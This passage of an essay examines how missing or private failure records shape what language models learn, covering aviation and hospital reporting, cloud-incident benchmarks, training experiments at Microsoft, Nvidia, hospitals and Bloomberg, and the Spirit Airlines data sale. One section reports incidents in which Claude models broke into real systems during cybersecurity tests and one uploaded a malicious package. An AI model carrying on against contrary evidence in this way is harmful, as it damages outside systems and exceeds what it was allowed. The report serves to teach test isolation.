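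Later training can change the probabilities that models give. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. They classed 14 of 16 models as optimistic. Their score adds the two answers and subtracts 100, so a model that gives 70% for success and 50% for failure scores +20, but so does one that gives 50% for success and 70% for failure. A positive score therefore shows a tendency to overrate whatever the question asks about, which isn't the same as optimism. Their comparison of models before and after later training is more useful: the score rose by 15 to 41 points in four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in five Qwen models. If later training can move stated probabilities that far, a lean in a finished chatbot's estimates is weak evidence of what was missing from its pretraining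 text.

Language models underpredicted success in trials and biological screens, where public records include many negative results, but produced too many effects in psychology, where journals omit most negative results. The results so far therefore don't support a general claim that models overpredict success. The difference between fields would fit the theory, but the tasks and models differed too much to be sure. Lee suggests comparing medical specialties instead, to see whether models make larger errors in those with more publication bias.

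Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that automated research could make the problem worse, because software that searches the literature, summarizes it and grades the result may favor positive findings at each step. Chauhan multiplies assumed biases of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 to get an amplification of about 2.2. Some amplification is plausible, but nobody has measured these figures in a working system.

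### Who can read safety records

Scientists never wrote down most of the failures missing from the literature. In dangerous work, where people often have to record failures, the main issue is who may read the records.

| Field | Open to the public | Confidential or internal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | Accident investigations and a database of de-identified incident reports | Most of what airlines collect in their own safety programs |
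| US health care | Published cases and summary statistics | Reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations |
| Cloud computing | Incident reports that providers choose to publish | Internal incident records and discussion |
| AI development | Incidents that developers disclose | Most test records and internal data |

Aviation is unusually open about its failures. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident investigations. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details and puts a selection of the reports in a searchable database. Some of these public reports could still be missing from a training corpus, because a crawler that only follows links could miss reports that appear only in response to a search.

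Airlines also run their own reporting programs and monitor data from routine flights. US rules protect much of the information they voluntarily share with the regulator from public disclosure. A model can therefore learn from detailed accounts of accidents and many near misses, but not from the full record of ordinary flights, which would show how often a mistake causes no harm.

Records of failure are less open in health care. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals report errors to specialist organizations and generally keeps those reports out of lawsuits. The protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record, but that record may show only which drug the patient received, while the report may explain why a nurse picked up the wrong vial. That explanation could well be more useful to a model that advises on hospital procedures.

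### Why confidentiality can enlarge the record

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots through a private channel, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

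People may stop writing reports of their mistakes if every report is published. A pilot who admits to a mistake could lose a license, and a doctor could face a lawsuit. When the US aviation regulator set up a reporting program in 1975, it soon handed it to NASA because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them.

Denmark's experience suggests how large the effect can be. A 2001 law made aviation reports confidential and protected people who reported honest mistakes from punishment. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality may not explain the whole increase. Even if Denmark had published only one in fifty of the new reports, the public would have seen at least 18, more than controllers used to file in a year.

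Forcing companies to release their safety records to AI developers could therefore leave models with less to learn from. Releasing de-identified accounts through a body that reporters trust is a safer option, and ASRS shows it can work for decades. Because people choose which incidents to report, though, a model could learn from ASRS how a mistake happens but not how common it is.

### What cloud providers publish

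Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, decide for themselves what to publish about most failures. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) looked for detailed public reports from nine services. They dropped three services because most of their reports had too little detail about causes and fixes, and Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reports. The other five services supplied 950 usable reports, of which 911 included a cause and 832 included a fix.

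Even a usable report can leave out the most important detail. In April 2022, Gmail delayed or rejected messages around the world for about an hour. According to Google's report, engineers had changed a setting to improve performance, the change affected how Gmail handled traffic, and reversing it solved the problem. The report doesn't identify the setting, so although engineers elsewhere can learn to introduce such changes gradually, they can't learn which change to avoid.

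Earlier studies of language models and incident reports had used private data, including Microsoft's internal incidents. Tran and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could repeat. They gave models a description of what had gone wrong, without the cause or the fix, and asked the models to supply both. Most of the scoring measured similarity of wording, so a wrong answer that repeats the symptoms can score well. The team therefore also graded by hand 375 causes and 375 fixes predicted by three older models.

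The models got 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the fixes right. Of the 99 correct causes, seven were precise, 90 matched the reference in meaning but left out details, and two contained factual errors. When the models were wrong, they often invented a plausible failure.

Lack of access to internal records could explain some of these errors, but so could the limited information in the task. The models had a short description of each incident, while an engineer on duty would have logs and measurements. Different faults can produce the same symptoms, and the study didn't test engineers on the same descriptions. In another experiment, two models received five similar past incidents with each new one. Their answers became somewhat closer in meaning to the official reports, especially for fixes, but the team didn't grade those answers by hand, so it isn't clear that more of them were correct.

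### Tests of laboratory hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests safety knowledge directly, with 765 multiple-choice questions based on the categories of US workplace safety rules and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. For each scenario, a model has to identify the hazards and predict what could go wrong. Of the 19 models in the latest version, the best answered about 86% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but none exceeded 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

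Missing private records probably don't explain most of the errors. The rules behind the questions are public, as are many guides to handling chemicals. The models did better on the questions than on the scenarios, which suggests that they had often learned a rule but failed to identify that it applied. Fine-tuning improved the smaller models substantially, so they could learn some of what they lacked from suitable examples. Specialized chemistry agents, which add tools to a language model, helped surprisingly little.

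A better test of the effect of missing records would compare how models do on near misses that laboratories kept private and on equally difficult ones from public reports, which *LabSafety Bench* doesn't do. If models did worse on the private cases, and improved when researchers showed them similar private reports, missing text would be the likely cause.

Language models' errors in hazard and incident tests are well documented. That private records would have prevented these errors, and that such errors have hurt anyone, are only inferences. To document a case, an investigator would have to show that a model gave dangerous advice, that someone followed it, and that a private report contained the missing warning. No such case seems to have been published. The Dulles crash shows that people can die when a warning stays private, but it doesn't show how often a language model would have passed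 the warning on.

### Incidents at AI developers

AI developers now keep their own safety records. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

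Other developers can learn from this account to check that a test environment is isolated, and not to assume that a model will stop when the evidence contradicts its instructions. Future models can also learn from it if developers train them on it. But outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from four incidents without knowing how many comparable tests were run, and they can't tell how many incidents other developers have not disclosed.

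Anthropic was less open about the pace of its research. It gave the independent evaluator METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

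As with ASRS, a trusted outsider read confidential records and published its conclusions. But NASA also publishes many of the de-identified accounts, so other researchers can draw their own conclusions. Readers of METR's assessment have to rely much more on METR's judgment. A model trained on the assessment would learn the estimate without most of the reasons for it.

The two cases also involve different kinds of knowledge. The incident reports describe a mistake that other developers want to avoid. The redacted evidence concerns how fast research is moving and perhaps what makes it faster. Publishing that evidence could help outsiders judge the risk but also help competitors move faster. A redaction by an AI company therefore doesn't always mean that safety knowledge is missing.

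### Gaps that protect

What a model learns can make it safer or more dangerous. A model that helps in a laboratory should learn that nitric acid can react violently with organic solvents in a waste bottle, because students have had accidents that way. It shouldn't learn how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. One useful test is whether the information helps people avoid harm more than it helps people cause it.

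One document can contain both a warning and a dangerous method. A report of a laboratory infection might describe a torn glove and a delayed call for medical help, along with the steps for growing the virus. An account of a computer break-in might warn that a test network was connected to the internet and also include working attack code. An editor can often keep the warning and remove the method, but must understand both, because a detail that looks incidental may be what makes the method work.

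Developers who filter training text by subject don't make this distinction. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested would probably also have removed a report about a laboratory accident if it named the organism and the technique. They didn't measure whether the filtered models became worse at helping legitimate laboratories prevent such accidents.

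## Training experiments that add private records

If models make mistakes because they have never read a company's records, training them on those records should help. Several organizations have tried this with their own archives. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between models trained with and without the records are still informative.

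### Microsoft's incident reports

In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft cloud services. They fine-tuned four GPT-3-era OpenAI models on older incidents and tested them on newer ones. Each model had to suggest a cause or a fix from the title and summary written when the incident was reported.

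The main score, BLEU-4, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a suggestion shares with what the engineers eventually wrote. The engineers who had handled the incidents also rated the suggestions for correctness, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Word overlap, causes | Word overlap, fixes | Engineers' rating, fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best untuned model | 2.83 | 2.18 | not rated |
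| Code-davinci-002, fine-tuned | 4.24 | 6.76 | 3.16 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 3.38 | 6.02 | 1.52 |

Fine-tuning raised the best overlap score by about 50% for causes and tripled it for fixes, but part of that gain probably came from imitating engineers' writing style. CodeBERT, a much smaller model, produced only two different fixes for all 1,780 test incidents but scored nearly as well as the best model. Engineers often write stock phrases such as "fix deployed to all regions", so a model can score well by repeating one.

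The engineers' ratings are therefore more useful, though only 25 engineers took part. They gave the two largest fine-tuned models average ratings of 2.6 to 2.9 for causes and 3.0 to 3.2 for fixes. These ratings are somewhat generous, since each engineer picked the best of a model's five suggestions and rated that one. One engineer was impressed that a model had found a cause the team had discovered only in its review afterwards. Nobody rated an untuned model, so the ratings can't show how much the private records contributed.

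### Showing a model similar incidents

Retrieval can use the same archive without changing the model, by supplying similar past incidents along with each new one.

In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), who all worked at Microsoft, tried this with about 101,000 incidents from a cloud provider they call CompanyX. For each new incident, they gave GPT-4 the 20 most similar past incidents and their causes. GPT-4's suggestions scored 24.8% higher than those of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, averaged over six measures of similarity to the engineers' own explanations. Engineers rated the correctness of GPT-4's suggestions 2.47 out of 5 and the fine-tuned model's 1.72.

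GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3 and could draw on about 98,000 past incidents, while GPT-3 had trained on 20,000. Without any past incidents, though, GPT-4 scored about 19% below the fine-tuned GPT-3. Text-davinci-003, an older model that also received 20 similar incidents, is a fairer comparison. Engineers rated it 1.69, almost the same as the fine-tuned GPT-3. Retrieval could therefore replace fine-tuning here, but most of the improvement in the engineers' ratings seems to have come from combining retrieval with a better model.

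Giving GPT-4 20 randomly chosen incidents raised its scores by only 5.9%, while giving it the 20 most similar ones raised them by 49.7%. GPT-4 was therefore using the content of the old reports, not just learning the format of an answer. In one example, it stated the cause in almost the same words as a retrieved report. That would help an on-call engineer, since faults often recur, but it isn't evidence that the model understood the system. About 19% of new incidents had a very close match in the archive and 11% had nothing similar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with new kinds of incidents.

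Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, compared fine-tuning and retrieval using the same model, GPT-3.5. Engineers had sorted 653 incidents from one Microsoft email service into categories by cause. The researchers used three quarters of these as past examples and tested both methods on the rest.

| Setup | Incidents given the right category |
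| --- | --- |
| GPT-4, no past incidents | 2.6% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on past incidents | 10.3% |
| GPT-4, past incidents found by a different search method | 25.7% |
| GPT-3.5, similar past incidents supplied | 76.1% |
| GPT-4, similar past incidents supplied | 76.6% |

Retrieval scored much higher, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage. The fine-tuned model had fewer than 500 training examples, spread over many rare categories, and its input was raw diagnostic data, while the others received summaries. GPT-4 without past incidents also had no access to the service's own category names, such as "HubPortExhaustion", so its 2.6% score may partly reflect missing vocabulary rather than failed diagnosis. Even the full system used a different name for a new kind of incident, which it labeled "I/O Bottleneck" and engineers later labeled "DiskFull".

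The third row of the table uses the same GPT-4 and the same archive, but the search measures similarity differently. That change cut accuracy by two thirds, so a company gains little from owning the right record if its software doesn't find it.

Current information about the incident also mattered. When the system had similar past incidents but only the alert text for the new one, it got 37.9% right. Replacing the alert text with automatically collected diagnostic data raised that to 68.9%, and summarizing the data raised it to 76.6%. A model can therefore fail because it lacks current data, even if it has the whole archive. An AI agent that can inspect a running system might make up some of that difference without more private text.

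### Nvidia's design documents

Training on private records worked better than retrieval in a test at the chip company Nvidia. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nvidia's researchers collected 23.1 billion tokens of internal material, about half of it chip design source code. The rest included documentation, testing code and 2.4 billion tokens of bug summaries. They continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 models on this material, mixed with a little public text. For the largest model, this took about 1.2% as much computing as the original pretraining.

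They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that they had developed with Nvidia's experts. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 70-billion-parameter models and for GPT-4:

| Subject | Llama 2 | ChipNeMo | Gain (points) | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's internal designs | 52.3 | 76.6 | 24.3 | 58.4 |
| Scripts for design tools | 64.9 | 73.9 | 9.0 | 77.4 |
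| Bug reports | 56.9 | 65.8 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| General circuit design | 67.0 | 71.7 | 4.7 | 79.0 |

The gain was largest on Nvidia's own designs, where ChipNeMo beat GPT-4 by 18 points, and smallest on general circuit design, where GPT-4 still scored higher. Each of the first three subjects had fewer than 100 questions, so ChipNeMo's small lead over GPT-4 on bug reports could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also wrote 88 questions based on internal documents and had people rate the answers from 1 to 7. They tested each model with and without a search that supplied eight short passages. The Llama 2 and ChipNeMo versions below were later trained in the same way to answer questions, so the difference between them comes from Nvidia's records.

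| Model | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.99 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4 | 2.84 | 4.52 |
| ChipNeMo 70B | 5.12 | 5.68 |

Search raised Llama 2's score by about 1.5 points, and training on the records raised it by about 3.1. ChipNeMo without search did better than GPT-4 with search. The questions came from internal documents, and ChipNeMo had probably trained on many of them, so this test shows that it learned their contents but not that it could reason about designs it hadn't read.

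Nvidia's result is the opposite of Microsoft's, perhaps because the passages its search returned often lacked context needed for the answer. For example, a passage might name a mailing list without explaining that it was the one to contact for help. At Microsoft, a new incident often resembled an old one whose report gave the answer. Nvidia's eight passages totaled about 4,000 characters, and current models can read far more at once, so the same test might favor retrieval today.

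The training methods differed as well. Ahmed and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small number of new ones. When Liu and colleagues tried that method on a 13-billion-parameter model, its average score on chip-design questions rose from 47.1 to at most 49.6, while retraining all the weights raised it to 57.7. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments at Microsoft may therefore have underestimated what a model could learn from incident reports.

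Training on raw records wasn't enough for every task. Nvidia's engineers use an in-house programming tool that has no public documentation, and GPT-4 solved none of the easy tasks for it. A version of ChipNeMo trained on the internal code but not on specialist examples solved 19% of them. Adding about 1,400 examples from Nvidia's experts, 480 of them scripts, raised this to 49%. Supplying descriptions of the relevant commands with each task raised it to 77%, but made the answers to the hardest tasks worse. GPT-4 didn't get the descriptions, so the test can't show whether it needed training or only documentation.

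The bug reports are the part of Nvidia's archive closest to knowledge about failures, but the results for them are weak. On summarizing the technical details of 30 long bug reports, Llama 2 scored 4.95 out of 7, the equivalent ChipNeMo model scored 5.00, and GPT-4 scored 6.30. Liu and colleagues suggest that summarizing needs little specialist knowledge. A model can summarize a bug report well without having learned anything from thousands of earlier bugs. A better test would be whether it could warn an engineer that a proposed design repeats an old mistake.

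### Hospital notes

In the test of hospital shorthand described earlier, Jia and colleagues also compared seven medical models with the general models they were built on. These are the results for six of them:

| Medical model | Added training text | Base model | Medical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeLLaMA 13B | Hospital notes and research papers | 61% | 84% |
| Meditron 8B | Guidelines and research papers | 49% | 62% |
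| Meditron 70B | Guidelines and research papers | 73% | 81% |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Chatbot dialogues, papers and exam questions | 73% | 80% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Undisclosed | 64% | 64% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Undisclosed | 83% | 80% |

MeLLaMA had by far the largest gain and was the only one of these models known to have trained on hospital notes. It did especially well on terms that are common in notes but rare online. However, the gain is hard to interpret because the test terms came from the MIMIC-IV hospital notes, which MeLLaMA had trained on, and its training data may have included the same notes used for the questions. The test doesn't show whether MeLLaMA would do any better on another hospital's notes.

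Public text helped too. Meditron 70B came within three points of MeLLaMA without any hospital notes, though it was much larger. The two OpenBioLLM models, which started from the newer Llama 3, gained nothing. This doesn't show that stronger models no longer need private medical records, because OpenBioLLM's developers haven't said what it trained on, and nobody in this comparison added hospital notes to a newer model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96% on the same test is better evidence that a general model can do well on this task.

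Medical training didn't clearly make the models safer. When Jia and colleagues asked directly about debunked medical claims, the medical models supported the claims in 17% of answers and the general models in 10%. The sample was small and most of the medical models had trained on public text, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of training on hospital notes.

Hospital records have also improved predictions about patients. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, trained a small model called NYUTron on about seven million of the system's clinical notes, then fine-tuned it to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days (*Nature*, 2023). Across five tasks, it improved on traditional methods by about 5% to 15% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Those methods mostly used structured data such as test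 results, so the comparison shows that notes contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a general language model would lack that information.

A 2025 study from the same hospital system, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, made that comparison with a one-billion-parameter model trained on web text and 80 billion tokens of clinical records. After fine-tuning on the prediction tasks, the model outperformed fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. It also transferred to an outside health system, so the study is the strongest evidence here that private records can be useful beyond the organization that supplied them. But the tasks were predictions from records, so the result doesn't show that the model would give doctors better advice.

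### Bloomberg's archive

General models overtook a specialist finance model within months. Bloomberg, the financial data company, built a 50-billion-parameter model in 2023 on roughly equal amounts of general and financial text, according to *Large Language Models in Finance* (2023). The financial half came from Bloomberg's private archive, but most of it was public writing, such as news, company filings, press releases and web pages.

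Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared BloombergGPT with OpenAI's models and with earlier general models. These are scores out of 100, with the best of three earlier models in the second column:

| Task | Earlier general model | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment in financial news and posts | 53.1 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 |
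| Classifying commodity headlines | 79.4 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Answering questions about financial reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 |

BloombergGPT beat the earlier models on three of the four tasks, and GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on the same three. BloombergGPT stayed ahead of GPT-4 at finding names, but an earlier general model with 20 billion parameters matched its score, so the archive probably doesn't explain that lead. GPT-4's largest lead was on financial reports, where a model gets the figures and has to calculate with them, which takes reasoning more than knowledge of finance. On the headlines, a small model trained on labeled examples scored 95.4, well above both BloombergGPT and GPT-4.

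All of these tests were public. The original paper, *BloombergGPT* (2023), also used 12 of Bloomberg's internal datasets, and the model had a large advantage over earlier general models on the internal sentiment tests, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 on the internal data, so although GPT-4 erased BloombergGPT's advantage on the public tests, it may not have done so on the company's own work.

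### Where the advantage lasts

The results broadly support the idea that private records help most with an organization's own vocabulary and systems. The 70-billion-parameter ChipNeMo improved about five times as much on Nvidia's designs as on general circuit design. MeLLaMA improved most on terms that rarely appear online.

The evidence is less clear on whether better general models remove the need for such records. They did on Bloomberg's public tests, and ChipNeMo's results show a similar effect on public tests of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Training on Nvidia's records raised the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on two such tests from 9.0% to 22.4% and from 30.8% to 43.4%. The 70-billion-parameter model started with higher scores, and after training on the same records it fell from 30.8% to 27.6% on the first test and rose from 51.0% to 53.8% on the second. The larger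 model had apparently already learned most of the useful information about Verilog in the records.

General ability helped much less with facts specific to Nvidia. GPT-4 outscored Llama 2 70B by 12 points on general circuit design but by only 6 on Nvidia's internal designs. Today's models would probably do better on both, because they can rule out more wrong answers by reasoning. But they still couldn't name an undocumented command in Nvidia's in-house tool unless someone supplied it.

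For a fact like that, retrieval is often more practical. A company can add yesterday's incident to a search index today, while a fine-tuned model needs more training to learn about it. Training may be worthwhile when answers depend on connections across thousands of documents, as they seem to have at Nvidia. None of these experiments compared full training with good retrieval on a current model, so it is unclear how often training is worthwhile today.

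### What the archives left out

These experiments mostly used formal documents, such as incident forms, specifications, clinical notes and company filings. Almost none of the experiments tested the informal discussion that practitioners might once have had on a public forum. Ahmed and colleagues report that the engineers' main advice for improving the models was to include the discussions among the people handling each incident. One engineer pointed out that the incident database doesn't contain everything. Liu and colleagues suggest that email and workplace chat could help an engineering assistant, but the breakdown of ChipNeMo's training data has no category for either.

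Private archives can also cover some failures better than others. Microsoft's database initially supplied 123,953 causes but only 23,544 fixes. The fixes came from written reviews, which teams skip for low-severity incidents. A model trained on these fixes would learn more about repairing serious outages than about the minor problems engineers deal with most days.

Like aviation's incident reports, a company's incident database can't show how often risky changes cause no trouble. A model that learns from the reports as if they were typical will overestimate how often such changes go wrong.

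The Microsoft, Nvidia and shorthand experiments measured whether answers were right or useful, but not whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. This matters because a wrong suggestion could make an investigation take longer, as one of Microsoft's engineers worried. Keng and Sun found that a medical model was more overconfident than its base model, which is a reason not to assume that specialist training improves calibration.

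The experiments also did not test whether a model had learned practitioners' norms, such as what engineers consider careless or what doctors consider improper. A model could learn some of these norms from an archive, since a bug report may include a colleague's objection to a risky shortcut. It could also learn a company's bad habits, and a test written by the company's own staff might count those as correct.

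Apart from the 2025 hospital study, there is little evidence that training on one organization's records improves results at others. Ahmed and colleagues warn that their models might behave unexpectedly on another company's services, and Chen and colleagues left tests on other Microsoft services to future work. This may not matter to a company that trains a model for its own staff, but an AI developer that buys the company's records for a general model needs them to improve answers for people who have never worked at that company.

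## What the market for private data sells and leaves out

A developer that buys a company's records gets what the staff happened to type, except what the seller, its lawyers and its workers insist on removing. The best-documented sale so far is Google's $10 million purchase of the internal records of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Because Spirit was bankrupt, the bids, the list of records and the objections went through a public court, whereas private sales usually leave no public record.

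### What Google bid for

These counts come from court filings described in *Google's Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* (Willing, 2026), except for the code count, which comes from TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines*.

| Records offered at auction | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft Teams items, mostly chat | 500 million |
| Emails | 100 million |
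| Files and other items in shared storage | 37.5 million |
| Lines of software code | 30 million |
| Payroll records | 3.4 million |
| Time-card records | 1.09 million |
| Employee records | 176,000 |
| Employee tax forms | 148,000 |

The sale to Google excluded customer data. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) lists 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty-program records among the exclusions.

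Google paid less than two cents per email or chat message, even if the whole price is attributed to them. This average doesn't show what the useful part of the archive is worth, since a Teams item can be a single word and much of the archive is presumably routine messages about things like shift swaps and lunch plans.

The bidding shows how much de-identification mattered. Google opened at $5 million. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, offered the same amount if an outside firm removed the identifying details, or $7 million if it could remove them with its own tools. Mercor later raised its $7 million offer to $10 million. Spirit chose Google's $10 million bid, with an outside firm doing the work, and kept a $7.5 million bid from Mercor as the fallback. Spirit's banker wrote that de-identification could decide the outcome. A rival offer of $12.5 million after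 the auction didn't change the result.

Mercor was therefore willing to pay $2 million more upfront to control the process. Doing the work in-house may simply be cheaper or faster, but it could also keep more of the detail that makes records useful for training.

Google's agreement required the outside firm to prevent anyone from linking a record to a particular consumer, while preserving "referential integrity across the data". This usually means replacing a name with the same substitute everywhere. Suppose a mechanic becomes "Employee 4417" in an email, a chat and a work order. A reader can still see that the mechanic reported a fault, tried a repair and had to repeat it a week later. If the substitute changed each time, these would look like three unrelated events. But using the same substitute throughout also makes it easier to work out who someone is, as the flight attendants' union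 pointed out.

### How the objections changed the sale

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected in August. According to Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, the union wanted only to remove information that could identify workers, not to stop the sale. It argued in its filing that the privacy terms protected customers, although most of the data concerned employees.

Pilots' unions also opposed selling confidential aviation safety information, according to ch-aviation's *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale*, and the airlines' lobby group, Airlines for America, backed them. In an October letter (Office of Rep. Hoyle, 2026), a group of lawmakers asked Google and Spirit to leave out any Microsoft 365 content that contained flight attendants' information. Microsoft 365 includes email and Teams, so that exclusion could have removed a large part of the archive.

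The flight attendants' union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google on November 17. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings to the list.

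Several of these files are an airline's formal records of what went wrong. A safety report may describe a near miss. Disciplinary and grievance files can also contain the norms practitioners work by, because a manager has to explain why an employee's conduct was unacceptable, and the employee may explain why colleagues would have done the same.

Much of what Spirit knew about failures may remain. Vasile reports that Google still gets most of the corporate information it wanted, including millions of emails and Teams chats. A mechanic who filed a safety report probably also messaged a supervisor about the fault.

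The damage depends on how often a failure appears only in the excluded files. Suppose an archive describes 1,000 repairs, of which 400 failed. If 100 of the failures appear only in safety records, removing those records lowers the apparent failure rate from 40% to 33%. If 300 appear only there, the rate falls to 14%. Nobody has published how much Spirit's safety records overlap with the rest of its archive, and the reported terms leave open whether an email discussing a safety report counts as a safety record.

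De-identification could remove more accounts of failures from the remaining messages. An email about a routine delay could come from thousands of people, but an email about an emergency landing at a small airport points to one crew, even without names, because the flight is public knowledge. In their letter, the lawmakers warned that combining communications, operational records and crew bases could identify small groups of workers. Because serious failures are usually unusual, careful de-identification would have to blur or delete them more often than ordinary events.

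Removing the safety files may still have been the right decision. Confidential reporting depends on trust, so selling old reports could discourage employees at airlines that are still flying from filing new ones.

### Archives of failed start-ups

Start-ups sell similar records on a smaller scale. Companies such as SimpleClosure and Sunset help founders close a business and sell what remains, including internal messages and code. Forbes described this trade in April 2026. Mercor, the losing bidder for Spirit's records, also deals in such data. Scale AI also bought 18 start-up codebases for SWE-Bench Pro, though it used the code to test models.

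Developers can use these archives to build simulated workplaces. A developer might copy a start-up's mailbox, chat channels, calendar and task list into a closed system, then turn a real episode from the archive, such as a customer's complaint about a late invoice, into a task for an AI agent. The agent has to find the relevant messages, correct the invoice and reply to the customer. Software checks the result, and reinforcement learning makes successful behavior more likely.

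The old messages make the task realistic because the information an agent needs is scattered, out of date or contradictory, as it often is in an office. But an agent can learn to search a messy inbox without learning how often a particular fix fails. The tasks also need results that software can check. A thread in which engineers argued for two weeks and gave up is harder to turn into a task than one that ended with a corrected invoice, so developers may leave out failed efforts even when they have bought the records.

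MIT Technology Review noted in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing such data with alternatives. The gains that Microsoft, Nvidia and hospitals measured came mostly from using an organization's records on its own work, so they don't show whether those records would help more than the alternatives elsewhere. A useful test would be to train one agent in a workplace built from a real archive and another in an invented workplace of similar size, then give both tasks from a third company. If the agent trained on the real archive did no better, the archive would mainly be valuable as a source of plausible clutter, which a developer could perhaps generate more cheaply.

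Start-up workers also have less protection than Spirit's staff did. Few start-ups have unions, and many close without going to court, so there may be nobody to demand that material be excluded from a sale and no public notice of the sale. A start-up's archive may therefore keep more of its record of failure than Spirit's, which could harm its workers.

### Licences for forums and journals

Forums and publishers sell text that people wrote for others to read. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Reddit's stock-market filing that month valued its data licences at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Stack Overflow signed agreements with Google and OpenAI the same year.

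Most of these posts were already free to read. A licence gives a developer legal permission and a reliable supply of new posts, but it doesn't recover discussion that has moved to private channels. Stack Overflow can license its large archive, but users now add very little to it.

Selling posts can also antagonize the people who write them. After the OpenAI agreement, some experts on Stack Overflow objected so strongly that they tried to delete or deface their own answers. Moderators restored the text and suspended accounts. These protests don't show that licensing caused much of the decline in posting, which had begun long before.

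Academic publishers sell text that is harder to get because much of it is behind subscriptions. In May 2024, Informa, which owns the academic press Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft that included an initial payment of more than $10 million. Wiley reported $23 million from a licence with a technology company it didn't name. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained that nobody had consulted them.

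Journal licences can supply specialist methods and results that open web pages lack. They also preserve publication bias, because a developer that licensed every journal in a field would still miss the null results that researchers never wrote up.

### What chatbot providers learn from their users

The large US chatbot developers appear to train on consumer chats by default, so they don't need to buy their users' conversations. If the engineer with the nightly outage tells a chatbot that its first suggestion didn't help and that allowing more connections made things worse, only the provider gets a record of what an expert asked and which advice failed.

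The logs also overrepresent some users and underrepresent others. Developers typically exclude business customers' chats from training, so an engineer whose employer pays for a chatbot may contribute nothing. Students, freelancers and employees who use personal accounts at work are probably overrepresented. People who handle confidential information may also be more likely to opt out.

Users' follow-up reports are also selective, because people have more reason to write again when a problem persists than when it is solved. A provider that counted only explicit reports might wrongly conclude that a good fix fails most of the time. It could correct for this by checking outcomes, for example by having an AI agent run software tests, but many professional problems have no automatic test.

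Outside researchers can study very little of this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used software to classify more than a million conversations so that people didn't have to read them. Such work can show what users ask about, but outsiders can't rerun it with their own categories, such as reports of failed repairs.

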